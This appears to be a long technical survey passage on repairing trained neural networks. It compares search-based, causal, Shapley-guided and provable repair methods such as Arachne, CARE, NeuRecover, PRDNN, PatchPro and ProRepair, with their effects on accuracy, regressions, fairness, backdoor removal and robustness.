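Sometimes a developer wants to move the boundary. Sohn and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female on a collection in which only 22% of the faces were female. The network misclassified 13.2% of the women and 2.7% of the men. They set α to 2 and repaired the network using 18 women's faces it had misclassified and the faces it had classified correctly.

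The error rate on women fell to 11.5% and the rate on men rose to 5.6%. This narrowed the gap from 10.5 to 5.9 percentage points, but more than half of the narrowing came from the increase in errors on men. If the test set has the same proportion of men and women as the whole collection, the network misclassified about six more men for every additional woman it got right, and its overall error rate rose from about 5% to 7%.

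With only two classes, a developer could also rebalance the network by changing the confidence threshold for predicting "female", without searching for new weights. That adjustment would be the natural comparison.

### Choosing neurons by their causal effect

Later methods mostly keep Arachne's two steps, localisation and search, and change one or both. *NeuRecover* (2022), for example, adds information from the network's training history. CARE, which Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced, chooses neurons by experiment. It holds one neuron at a fixed value, runs many inputs through the network and measures how badly the network behaves on average. After doing this for every hidden neuron, it keeps the 10% with the largest effects and uses a particle swarm to find new weights for them. The swarm minimises this quantity:

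cost = (1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

Here a larger α protects accuracy, the opposite of its role in Arachne. "Unwanted behaviour" can be anything a developer can measure, such as how often a network's prediction changes when only a person's gender changes. Sun and colleagues tested CARE on unfair predictions, on violations of safety rules by networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and on backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a network. In these experiments, a small white square in the corner of any image made the network give the attacker's chosen label.

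They compared CARE's localisation with three alternatives, using the same search for each. The table shows their results averaged over three backdoored networks and six fairness repairs.

| Weights open to change | Reduction in backdoor success | Reduction in unfairness | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the largest causal effect | 99.5% | 61.9% | 1.5 points |
| Neurons with the largest gradients | 27.4% | 73.6% | 17.8 points |
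| Random neurons | 6.4% | 73.7% | 11.8 points |
| All weights, same search time | 36.2% | 67.8% | 20.1 points |

Localisation made a large difference when repairing backdoors. An attacker trains a backdoor for a single purpose, so a few neurons may be responsible for most of it, whereas a confusion between cats and dogs may involve many more. In the fairness repairs, adjusting randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness even more than adjusting the ones CARE chose, but CARE's choice preserved more accuracy.

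The backdoor results call for some caution. CARE used the same test images to search for weights and to measure its success, so there was no held-out set. Sun and colleagues assumed that the developer does not know the trigger, so they reconstructed it from the network's behaviour. They then measured the repair with the reconstructed trigger, which is an imperfect copy of the attacker's square. Their measure also counts an attack as defeated whenever the network stops giving the attacker's label, even if its new answer is wrong.

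### Several errors, changing weights and missing labels

Car makers care more about some errors than others. For *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues worked with companies that had assigned a risk level to each kind of misclassification, with mistakes about pedestrians among the most critical. Their method, DistrRep, searches for a separate fix for each critical error, then uses the risk levels to combine the fixes into one network. They report that, in tests with three networks on driving images, it outperformed both retraining and repair methods that ignore risk. Separate fixes are easier to find, but two that move the same boundary in opposite directions will conflict when combined, though the risk levels give the developer an explicit reason to prefer one.

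Arachne chooses its list of weights once, before the search. Changing those weights alters the gradients used to choose them, so the list may no longer suit a partly repaired network. *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adapting the repair as the search proceeds.

When a network controls a machine such as a car, nobody can say whether a single command to accelerate was correct, but it is easy to check whether the car kept a safe distance. *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ContrRep, which therefore runs each candidate patch in a simulator and uses the share of tests passed as the patch's fitness. ContrRep searches by differential evolution, as Arachne does, but keeps every weight between half and double its original value.

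Simulations are slow, so a faster version of ContrRep first runs the failed test that came closest to passing. If the patched controller still fails it, the tool skips the other failed tests, on the assumption that the controller would fail those too. It treats passed tests similarly, starting with the one that came closest to failing. Lyu and colleagues report that ContrRep repairs controllers effectively, but they planted the faults themselves and included the damaged weights in the list given to the search. Their experiments show how well a search can undo known damage, which is easier than correcting errors left by training.

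### Shapley-guided repair

CARE's localisation becomes slow on large networks because it tests neurons one by one. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which uses Shapley values to estimate each neuron's contribution to an output. In game theory, these values divide a team's winnings according to what each player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Calculating them exactly is impractical for a large network, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass.

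For backdoors, it calculates these contributions for an image containing the trigger, in both the attacked network and a clean version of it. It looks for the layers where the contributions differ most, and then for the neurons within those layers. It also uses a new search algorithm, which draws candidate patches from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually reshapes that distribution to learn which weights need to change together.

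Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three backdoored image classifiers and measured the results on separate test images. On the largest, VGG16, SHARPEN took about three minutes, compared with eleven hours for CARE, and reduced the success of three kinds of backdoor by 87% to nearly 100%. CARE hardly reduced them on that network. On the two smaller networks, CARE also worked, and SHARPEN's advantage was mostly in accuracy. When they let SHARPEN change random neurons instead of the ones it had identified, one backdoor's success fell by only 0.5%, compared with 99% for the identified neurons.

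These backdoor results have limited practical value because the repair requires a clean network, and a developer who still has one could simply go back to it. SHARPEN also reduced the success of gradient-based attacks by 95% on one network and almost 100% on another, with less than one point of accuracy lost. But Sun and colleagues generated the attack images before the repair, so the result does not cover new attacks on the repaired network. They did not test SHARPEN on ordinary misclassifications like those Arachne targets, and they say the computation needed to estimate Shapley values is an obstacle to using the method on much larger models.

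## Repairs that limit what else changes

Arachne accepts a patch that makes the network fail on inputs it previously handled correctly, as long as the patch corrects enough other failures. For some operators, the new failures outweigh the corrected ones even when overall accuracy rises. Researchers have tried to limit new failures by searching for patches that cause very few, and by solving for a weight change that provably meets a list of requirements.

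### Why fewer new errors can matter more than accuracy

Before a company puts a network into a safety-critical product, engineers may have to judge whether each of the network's failures is acceptable and explain it to the customer. After a repair, they have to do this for every new failure. *NeuRecover* argues that this work can make a repair not worth making, even if it corrects more inputs than it breaks.

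In one of its experiments, retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier with extra data raised accuracy from 74.6% to 76.0%, a net gain of about 145 images out of 10,000. The reported rates imply that retraining fixed about 970 misclassifications and introduced about 825. An engineer who had already reviewed the old network's 2,542 failures would have about 825 new ones to examine.

NeuRecover's developers also held an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies, who all wanted to target particular failures. Some cared most about errors on one class, such as stop signs, whatever the network mistook them for. Others cared about one particular wrong answer, such as reading any other sign as "go ahead".

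*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* distinguishes two levels of requirement. An operator may ask only that overall accuracy does not fall, or may ask that every input of the targeted kind that the network got right before the repair stays right. Customers used to ordinary software may expect the stricter level without knowing how hard it is to achieve with a network.

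### Using the training history

A network's answers keep changing during training, so an image that the finished network gets wrong may have been right one epoch earlier. NeuRecover's developers assumed that such failures are relatively easy to correct. Their tool compares the finished network with an earlier version and picks out regressed images, which went from right to wrong, and improved images, which went from wrong to right. It then selects weights that meet three conditions:

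- The weight changed a lot between the two versions.
- It strongly affects the regressed images, judged by both the slope of the loss and the signal passing through the weight.
- It does not strongly affect the improved images.

NeuRecover searches for new values with a particle swarm, as the 2019 version of Arachne did, but its fitness formula uses the shares of failures corrected and correct inputs preserved rather than the numbers. It also protects the correct inputs that are closest to being wrong, whereas Arachne chose which correct inputs to protect at random.

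In the experiments, the tool looked back only one epoch. At that point, depending on the network, between 7% and 41% of the inputs that later failed the test had produced a correct output, so most failures had no recent correct output to restore.

The history helped. When the developers dropped the condition about improved images, the break rate rose in seven of nine networks, by a factor of up to 3.4. The fitness formula had a larger effect. Restoring Arachne's formula multiplied the break rate by about 4 to 13 on the six networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

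NeuRecover's developers compared it with Arachne on nine networks, each trained for five and for ten epochs. They chose which weights to change and ran the search on images held back from training, then measured the results on a separate test set. NeuRecover broke fewer inputs in 12 of the 18 cases. Its break rate stayed below 10%, while Arachne's reached almost 40%. However, NeuRecover lowered overall accuracy in 11 cases. The developers had to rebuild the 2019 Arachne from its description, and they did not test the 2022 version, which also considers correct inputs when it chooses weights.

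They then targeted one kind of error in each dataset, cats mistaken for dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts mistaken for T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. Each cell below gives the share of the targeted class's failures that the method corrected, followed by the break rate over all classes.

| Network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
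| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9% / 2.0% | 49.4% / 23.7% | 9.4% / 8.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 8.2% / 0.5% | 19.1% / 2.9% | 22.5% / 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 2.0% / 0.3% | 9.5% / 0.7% | 15.3% / 2.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0% / 0.2% | 70.3% / 15.7% | 9.2% / 2.3% |

NeuRecover has by far the lowest break rates, but it also corrected very few failures. With VGG16 on Fashion-MNIST, it corrected about five of 243 mislabelled shirts. Not counting corrections to other classes, NeuRecover broke two to five correctly classified images for each targeted failure it corrected, compared with three to five for Arachne and four to nine for retraining. Part of NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne therefore seems to come from making smaller repairs. A fairer test would adjust both tools until they corrected the same number of failures,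 then compare how many images each broke.

### Trying to break nothing

In the Fujitsu case study, the team attempted the stricter level of repair on a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes. The company had collected 10,186 images for security applications. Nobody had recorded the training history, so the team used NeuRecoverLite, a simplified tool that looks for weights affecting the failures but not the correctly classified inputs.

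The repairs targeted types of photograph rather than output classes. One experiment focused on partly hidden cars, and another on cars seen from the front or back. A third also used front and back views, but made them rare in the training data and common in the repair data to imitate conditions that change after deployment.

The team changed the search to discourage patches that broke protected images. In the settings they describe, preserving all the protected images counted four to eight times as much as correcting all the failures. An optional rule set a patch's fitness to zero if it broke even one protected image. Half of the swarm also started from the network's original weights, so the search began with candidates that broke nothing.

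They tried 66 settings, with ten runs of each. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid new errors on some images the network had previously got right. For front and back views, they found settings that caused no such errors and slightly raised accuracy. The gain was even smaller when these views had been rare in training. They used the test images to choose which repairs to report, picking those with the fewest new errors, so the results are probably too favourable.

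When the team allowed no breaks on either the training or the test data, a patch typically corrected one image or none. Some patches hardly changed the weights. The team thinks partly hidden cars were harder because objects can cover a car in so many ways. Because every correction counted equally, the search also tended to fix failures that were easy to correct or had many similar cases. An operator's most serious failure may be hard to correct and have few similar cases.

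Protecting more images made the results worse. With a preservation weight of 6, one broken image lowers the fitness by 6/500 = 0.012 when the tool protects 500 images, but by only 0.006 when it protects 1,000. The reward for correcting a failure stays the same, so the search is more likely to select repairs that break protected images. A developer who adds protected images therefore has to raise the preservation weight.

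### Predicting repairs and breaks

A developer could save time by knowing in advance which inputs a repair is likely to affect. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tried to predict this from four measures of the original network's output: how spread out the probabilities were, the gap between the two highest, the probability of the correct label, and the loss. They used Arachne to make nine patches, for the three most common errors in each of three datasets, and trained simple prediction models on the outcomes.

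They scored the models by ROC-AUC. For breaks, this is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen input that broke than for a randomly chosen one that did not. The average was 0.931 for breaks and 0.768 for repairs, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Breaks may be easier to predict than repairs because they mostly happen to inputs that the network only just classified correctly. A small change in the weights can push such an input over the decision boundary, while most correct inputs are far from it. A repair has to move an input towards one particular label, which depends on the error the patch targets, and none of the four measures contains this information. A patch for cats mistaken for dogs may correct a cat that the network labelled a dog with fairly high confidence, yet do nothing for a truck that it nearly classified correctly. Ishimoto and colleagues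 also found that the values of the measures overlapped more between repaired and unrepaired failures than between broken and unbroken inputs.

The scores come from samples with equal numbers of broken and unbroken inputs, but breaks are much rarer in practice. Suppose a patch will break 20 of 1,000 inputs that the network handles correctly. At the error rates that Ishimoto and colleagues report, a model would flag about 18 of those 20, along with about 158 of the other 980, so only about one flagged input in ten would break. The models were also trained and tested on the same nine patches, so the scores do not measure how well they would predict the effects of a new patch.

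### Turning a correct answer into a linear constraint

A search that finds no acceptable patch leaves the developer unsure whether one exists. Provable repair can sometimes settle this by writing each requirement as an inequality and solving all the inequalities together.

A tiny invented network shows how. Its input is a single number x, measured from a photograph of a sign. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "speed limit". Its two neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero:

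neuron 1 = max(0, x)

neuron 2 = max(0, x − 1)

score = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

A stop sign with x = 3 gets a score of 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, which is wrong. The developer wants a score of at least 0.5 and may change the weights on x, which are both 1. If they become 1 + a and 1 + b, and both neurons stay on (above zero), then:

score = 3(1 + a) − 2 × (3(1 + b) − 1) = −1 + 3a − 6b

The requirement becomes 3a − 6b ≥ 1.5, a linear constraint on the weight changes a and b. Changing b moves the score twice as much as changing a, so the smallest total change is a = 0 and b = −0.25. With more weights and more inputs, a standard linear programming solver can find the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints. A classifier with ten classes needs nine constraints per image, one for each label that must score below the correct one.

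The same method can protect inputs that the network already classifies correctly. Suppose a speed limit sign has x = 3.5. Its original score is −1.5, but the repair raises it to 0.25, so the network now misclassifies the sign. To prevent this, the developer could add the constraint −1.5 + 3.5a − 7b < 0. However, the stop sign's constraint requires a − 2b to be at least 0.5, which puts the speed limit sign's score at 0.25 or more. No change to these two weights can therefore meet both constraints while the neurons stay on.

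That condition causes most of the difficulty. The repair moves the point where neuron 2 switches on from x = 1 to about x = 1.33. At x = 1.2, neuron 2 is now off, so a formula that assumes it is on gives the wrong score. In a deep network, changing one early weight can switch many later neurons, and finding the best repair for even a single layer is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

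In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid this with PRDNN, a method that uses two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on. The other uses those on/off settings with the new weights to calculate the output. For x = 1.2, neuron 2 stays on and passes on 0.75 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.1. The output now depends linearly on the changes to any one layer, however large they are. The solver either finds the smallest change to that layer that works or proves that no change to it can. A drawback is that the repaired network has two sets of weights.

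### From listed inputs to whole regions

A repair of this kind guarantees the right answer only for the inputs on the list. PRDNN can also cover infinitely many inputs if the network uses a piecewise-linear activation function such as ReLU. A linear region is a set of inputs that switch on the same neurons. Within a region, the score is a linear function of the input, so a score that is high enough at the corners is high enough everywhere between them. In the example, the repaired network scores 1.5 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 3, so every input between 1 and 3 scores at least 0.5. The copy with the old weights keeps the corners from moving during the repair.

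Just below x = 1, where neuron 2 is off, the score is 1 instead of 1.5. A repaired network's output can therefore jump at the edge of a linear region, and PRDNN checks each such point once from each side.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three networks. One came from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions.

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered by the guarantee | Effect on unseen failures | Damage |
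|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, nine ImageNet classes | 727,626 | 752 difficult photographs | Not measured | Accuracy down 5.3 points |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 digits, each with any amount of fog from none to full | Accuracy on foggy digits up from 19.5% to 62.4% | Accuracy down 2.4 points |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | Ten flat slices of the input space | 5,176 of 5,466 violations corrected | None of 5,466 correct inputs broken |

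For SqueezeNet, the solver proved that two of the ten layers could not meet all the requirements and ran out of time on another. Ordinary fine-tuning also corrected all 752 photographs but lost 13 to 15 points of accuracy. PRDNN's loss is somewhat understated because it comes from the layer that lost the least accuracy on the same validation images. On foggy digits, well-tuned fine-tuning generalised better to other digits than PRDNN's repair, which was guaranteed for 100 digits. Fine-tuning reached 79.5% accuracy for a loss of 3.2 points.

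ACAS Xu takes five inputs, and the safety property that the network violated covers a five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur could calculate linear regions only along lines and flat planes for a network of this size, so they repaired ten planes chosen at random. The 290 remaining violations show that the repaired network still breaks the property elsewhere. The property also allows either of two answers, which a linear program cannot express, so they required whichever of the two the original network ranked higher. This condition is stricter than the property and could rule out some valid repairs.

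REASSURE (Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, 2022) does not change the original weights. For each failure, it adds a small patch network and a second network that confines the patch to the linear region around that failure. APRNN (Zhe Tao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary architecture instead of adding a second copy of the network. To cover a box-shaped region, it requires the same neurons to be on at every corner, which makes the network linear throughout the box. But a 16-dimensional box has 65,536 corners, and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such repair took APRNN more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

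Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, show that a guarantee for listed inputs may provide little assurance about nearby ones. They repaired a digit classifier using 50 adversarial images, each within a small distance of an ordinary image. They then tested each repaired network on other adversarial images from the same 50 neighbourhoods and ran a new attack on it. PatchPro is their own method, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training that offers no proof.

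| Method | Listed images corrected | Other adversarial images correct | Neighbourhoods that withstood the new attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 63% | 2% | 0.7 |
| APRNN | 100% | 65% | 8% | 3.6 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 98% | 100% | 82% | 0.4 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

PRDNN corrected every listed image, but the new attack found a failure in 49 of the 50 neighbourhoods. TRADES missed one listed image but protected far more of the neighbourhoods, though it did much worse with larger ones.

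### PatchPro and ProRepair

PatchPro leaves the original network unchanged and trains a patch network for each neighbourhood. When an input falls inside a neighbourhood, the tool adds that patch's output to the original network's output. A verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a region, supplies the loss for training the patch. Once that loss reaches zero, the verifier has proved that every input in the neighbourhood gets the right label.

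For inputs outside all the neighbourhoods, PatchPro chooses patches according to the original network's label. Chi and colleagues report that this protected 93.4% of test images from new attacks on one CIFAR-10 network and 88.3% on another. Those figures equal the two networks' accuracies on unaltered images. In the test, PatchPro chose the patches from the clean image and kept them for the attacked versions, but a deployed system would receive only the attacked image. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such images and recover their labels, but the reported protection assumes that this step works.

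They also tried to repair 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated Property 2, a rule about a distant and much slower aircraft. PatchPro repaired all 35. For each network, it corrected all 5,000 separate violations and changed none of the answers on another 5,000 test inputs, though each patch was as large as the original network. PRDNN changed an average of 89% of the answers on those test inputs. PRDNN caused no new errors in Sotoudeh and Thakur's own experiment, but they repaired a different property and checked different inputs.

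ProRepair, the method of Ma and colleagues, works on the early layers, which extract features from the input. APRNN and PRDNN usually change the last few layers, and Ma and colleagues argue that this can disrupt how the network classifies everything else. ProRepair repairs a region in these steps:

1. It looks for the input in the region that violates the requirement most.
2. It finds a small box of feature values, near those of that input, for which a verifier can prove that the later layers give the right answer.
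3. It trains the early layers until the input's features fall inside the box.
4. It asks the verifier whether the whole region is now correct. If the verifier can't confirm this, ProRepair splits the region in two and repeats the process on the pieces.

The proof comes from the final check, so ProRepair does not guarantee the smallest change. When given a list of specific inputs, it skips the splitting and the search for the worst input. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues gave each method 100 corrupted digits that a small classifier had misclassified, then tested each repair on 9,000 other digits with the same corruption. The table shows averages over 15 sets of corrupted images.

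| Method | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% |

REASSURE preserved accuracy perfectly but corrected hardly any unseen failures. Ma and colleagues compare it to a look-up table. Each patch affects only a tiny region, so it does no damage elsewhere but also doesn't generalise.

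Ma and colleagues also tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated Property 2. It repaired all 36, in about 1 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired eight. APRNN was the only method they compared it with on this task. They describe APRNN as the best existing method, but PatchPro had already repaired 35 such networks. They did not measure what else changed in the 36 repaired networks. ACAS Xu has no public training or test data, but Chi and colleagues measured such changes without it by comparing the networks' answers before and after repair.

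VeRe (2024), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, uses a verifier to choose which neurons to repair when data is scarce, but it does not prove that the repaired network meets the requirement.

### What the proof covers

A successful region repair guarantees that the network's output satisfies the stated inequalities for every input in the region, but it does not limit changes outside it. Ma and colleagues used 50 images to repair a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, and three methods provably corrected all 50. On unseen images with the same trigger, accuracy was 90% with ProRepair, 37% with PRDNN and 30% with APRNN. Finding the smallest change in the weights does not prevent damage either, because a small change can alter many answers. On a network for reading house numbers, PRDNN corrected all 50 listed images, but overall accuracy fell from 95% to 42%. A developer can add correct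 inputs to the list, but this protects only those inputs and may leave the solver with no solution.

The proof also depends on the requirement being right. ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. Ma and colleagues state the requirement for a distant aircraft both ways, once with "clear of conflict" scoring highest and once with it scoring lowest. A solver would enforce either version, just as it would enforce the wrong label on an image.

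Network size limits region repair more than repair of listed inputs. PRDNN and ProRepair can guarantee the repair of listed images on ResNet18, which has millions of weights. For regions, the verifier must calculate bounds on the output of every layer, and these bounds become less precise as the network gets deeper. PatchPro provides no proof on VGG19, ResNet18 and larger networks, where it trains patches on sampled feature values instead. On a small CIFAR-10 network, ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts when 160 of an image's 3,072 values could vary.

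ProRepair also repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, but only by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the original is the only 8-bit image in each region.

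## Sixteen repair methods under one protocol

Developers of repair methods have mostly tested them on different networks and data, so their repair rates are hard to compare. Apricot's developers first tested it only on CIFAR-10. GenMuNN, which makes random changes to suspicious weights, has results only on MNIST, and DistrRep only on a driving dataset that few other researchers use. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* compared sixteen methods, including Apricot, HUDD, DeepRepair, Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover and I-REPAIR, using the same tests on five image classifiers.

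### Data leakage

Some earlier evaluations tested repaired networks on data that had also been used to repair them or to choose between them, which is called data leakage. The *Comprehensive Study* cites the papers on DeepRepair and FSGMix as examples of nonstandard evaluation.

Choosing the repaired network with the best test score can make a method appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a method leaves a network's true accuracy unchanged, but chance moves each repaired network's test score up or down by about half a percentage point. The best of 20 such networks will score about 0.9 points above the original on average. Many of the accuracy gains reported for repair methods are not much larger.

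To prevent leakage, the researchers divided the images into four sets:

- **The training set** produced the original network.
- **The repair set** supplied any additional images that a method needed. For most datasets, it was half of the original test set.
- **The validation set** decided which repaired network to keep. It usually came from the training images, before the network was trained.
- **The test set**, the other half of the original one, served only for the final measurement.

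They ran each method three times on each network. The last column below gives the number of test images the original network got wrong, calculated from its accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Test images | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 | 105 |
| UTKFace | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 | 191 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 | 689 |
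| CIFAR10S | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 | 3,446 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 | 7,075 |

UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and CIFAR10S is a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images are in colour and others are not.

The protocol is weaker on ImageNet. Training a network that large takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers downloaded a pretrained one. They took the validation images from ImageNet's training set, which the network had probably already seen. It is likely to be unusually accurate on those images, which makes them a poor guide to which repair will work best on new ones. This could lead to a worse choice of repair, but it would not inflate the final score, because the test images were separate.

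### Methods that failed to run or ruined the network

Sixteen methods and five networks make 80 combinations, of which 63 gave usable results. In ten of the others, the method did not suit the network or the data. VeRe, for instance, worked only on the CIFAR10 network, and NeuRecover needs earlier versions of a network, which the researchers did not have for ImageNet. Two more failed partway through. 3M, a method that solves for small weight changes in several layers, ran out of memory on ImageNet, and NeuRecover could not identify the neurons responsible for failures on CIFAR10S.

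In the remaining five combinations, the method ran but lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Editable Training, which trains a network so that a few more training steps can correct an error, did this on three of the five networks. Apricot and HybridRepair each did it once, on ImageNet.

All five ruined networks came from methods that work on the whole model. The study gives no repair rates for those networks, so the averages for whole-model methods leave out their worst results and understate the risk of using one on a new network.

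### How much the methods repaired

The study measures repair rates on failures in the test set, which none of the methods had used. The table shows averages over the usable combinations.

| Part of the network repaired | Methods | Usable combinations | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
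| Single layers | 2 | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Individual neurons | 8 | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

Even the best group left about 85% of unseen failures uncorrected. Methods corrected more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 usable combinations. Whole-model methods did so in 10 of 25 combinations, compared with 1 of 38 for all the others.

The researchers attribute the advantage of whole-model methods to training all the weights together, since changing only a few neurons can upset their balance with the rest. That may be right, but a simpler possible explanation is that several of these methods also train the network further on additional images. Attaoui and colleagues found with road scenes that further training can help by itself. The sixteen methods do not include ordinary fine-tuning on the repair set, so the comparison does not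 show how much of the gain required a special repair method.

FSGMix, GenMuNN and VeRe never lowered accuracy. This means little for GenMuNN, which corrected nothing on four of the five networks, or for VeRe, which ran on only one network and corrected about 0.5% of its errors, roughly four images. FSGMix made larger changes on ImageNet, where accuracy rose slightly even though the network now misclassified about 880 images it had got right before.

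I-REPAIR did much worse than its developers' results suggest. Henriksen and colleagues designed it to protect existing behaviour, but in this comparison it severely reduced accuracy on four networks and had an average negative flip rate of 4.05%. The researchers who ran the comparison blame overly aggressive changes to the weights, but they generally used each method's default settings, which may be too strong for networks other than those in the original paper.

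### From percentages to images

The study's printed formula for the repair rate divides the number of corrected failures by the number of all test inputs, but the reported values can't have come from it. The MNIST network got only 2.1% of the test images wrong, so no repair could score above 2.1% under that formula, yet Apricot scores over 70%. The values make sense only if the number of corrected failures was divided by the total number of failures.

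Read that way, the percentages convert into numbers of images.

| Method and dataset | Errors before | Corrected | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot, MNIST | 105 | about 78 | about 20 |
| Apricot, CIFAR10S | 3,446 | about 90 | about 133 |
| Editable Training, CIFAR10S | 3,446 | about 1,257 | about 1,240 |
| Arachne, ImageNet | 7,075 | about 24 | about 27 |

Editable Training corrected 36.49% of the errors on CIFAR10S, far above the average for any group. But about 12.4% of the 10,000 test images went from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed at about 65.5%. The original network had classified 6,554 images correctly, which makes the break rate about 19%. Editable Training would rank among the best repairs in the study by repair rate alone, and the nearly unchanged accuracy hides both the corrections and the new errors.

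Arachne on ImageNet is the opposite case. Accuracy barely moved because Arachne barely changed the network. It corrected 24 of 7,075 errors (0.34%) and broke 27 images that the network had classified correctly. For an operator who has to review every new failure, 27 is much better than 1,240, but Arachne corrected too few errors to be much of a repair.

### Why Arachne's rates are so much lower here

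Sohn and colleagues reported that Arachne removed 61.3% of the unseen errors it targeted. Their result differs from the *Comprehensive Study*'s mainly because each of their patches targeted one misclassification type, while the *Comprehensive Study* counts all of a network's errors together. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000 misclassification types, and the network made only 7,075 test errors. No single type can account for many of them, and a patch to a few weights has no common mistake to correct.

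Sohn and colleagues found 7.4% with a random mixture of CIFAR-10 failures, which supports this explanation. The *Comprehensive Study* found 5.4% on its CIFAR10 network, which is close given that the two networks differed in design and accuracy.

Network size probably also matters. Sohn and colleagues used networks much smaller than DenseNet121, and a few weights have more influence on the output of a smaller network. Arachne may also have received different failures in the two studies. The *Comprehensive Study* lists it among the methods that need only training data, whereas Sohn and colleagues gave it failures from half of the test set.

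Both figures are correct. The 61.3%, together with the damage to the other class, is relevant to a developer who needs to remove one dangerous confusion, while the 0.34% is relevant to one who hopes a patch will improve a large network in general.

### Larger networks

The researchers conclude that current methods suit small networks better than large ones. Their main example, Apricot, corrected about 74% of the errors on MNIST but 2.6% on CIFAR10S, and it ruined the ImageNet network. FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD corrected more failures on ImageNet than the search-based methods did, without reducing accuracy.

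The decline affects users, but network size may not be the cause. The five networks also differ in architecture, training images, number of classes and initial error rate. Editable Training corrected failures well on CIFAR10S, the second-largest network, but ruined the smaller UTKFace and CIFAR10 networks. Testing the effect of size alone would require repairing several networks of the same design but different sizes, all trained on the same images. The study also used only one trained network per dataset, so it can't show how much the results would vary between networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

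### Adversarial robustness

A repair can correct ordinary errors and still make a network easier to attack. To measure this, the researchers altered test images slightly to fool each repaired network and recorded the attack success rate. Their formula again divides by all test inputs, and again the values don't fit. After repair with FSGMix, the attack success rate on CIFAR10S was 80.5%, although the network classified only about 66% of the unaltered images correctly and the formula counts an attack only on an image that was right beforehand. The figures must be shares of the correctly classified images:

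attack success rate = correctly classified images that fail after the attack ÷ all correctly classified images

Apricot and Editable Training had the best results. On MNIST, the attack success rate fell from about 80% to 23% after Apricot and 16% after Editable Training. Apricot also reduced it from 65% to 21% on CIFAR10, but attacks became slightly more successful on CIFAR10S and UTKFace. Reductions this large are surprising because neither method was designed to defend against attacks. The networks may have become more robust, or only harder to fool with the attack used in the study. DeepProv's repairs stopped some attacks but made others more effective, which is a reason not to assume that the networks became more robust.

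HUDD did best on accuracy, with a relative gain of 5% on CIFAR10S, and worst on robustness, which it reduced on every network. The researchers suggest that it overfits to the small number of failures it trains on. The HUDD paper measured only accuracy, so it would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Choosing the repair with the highest accuracy could be a mistake for a car sensor that attackers might target.

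### Fairness

The researchers measured fairness on two datasets, comparing people of different races in UTKFace and coloured with uncoloured images in CIFAR10S. They used the average gap between the two groups:

unfairness = (gap in false positive rates + gap in true positive rates) ÷ 2

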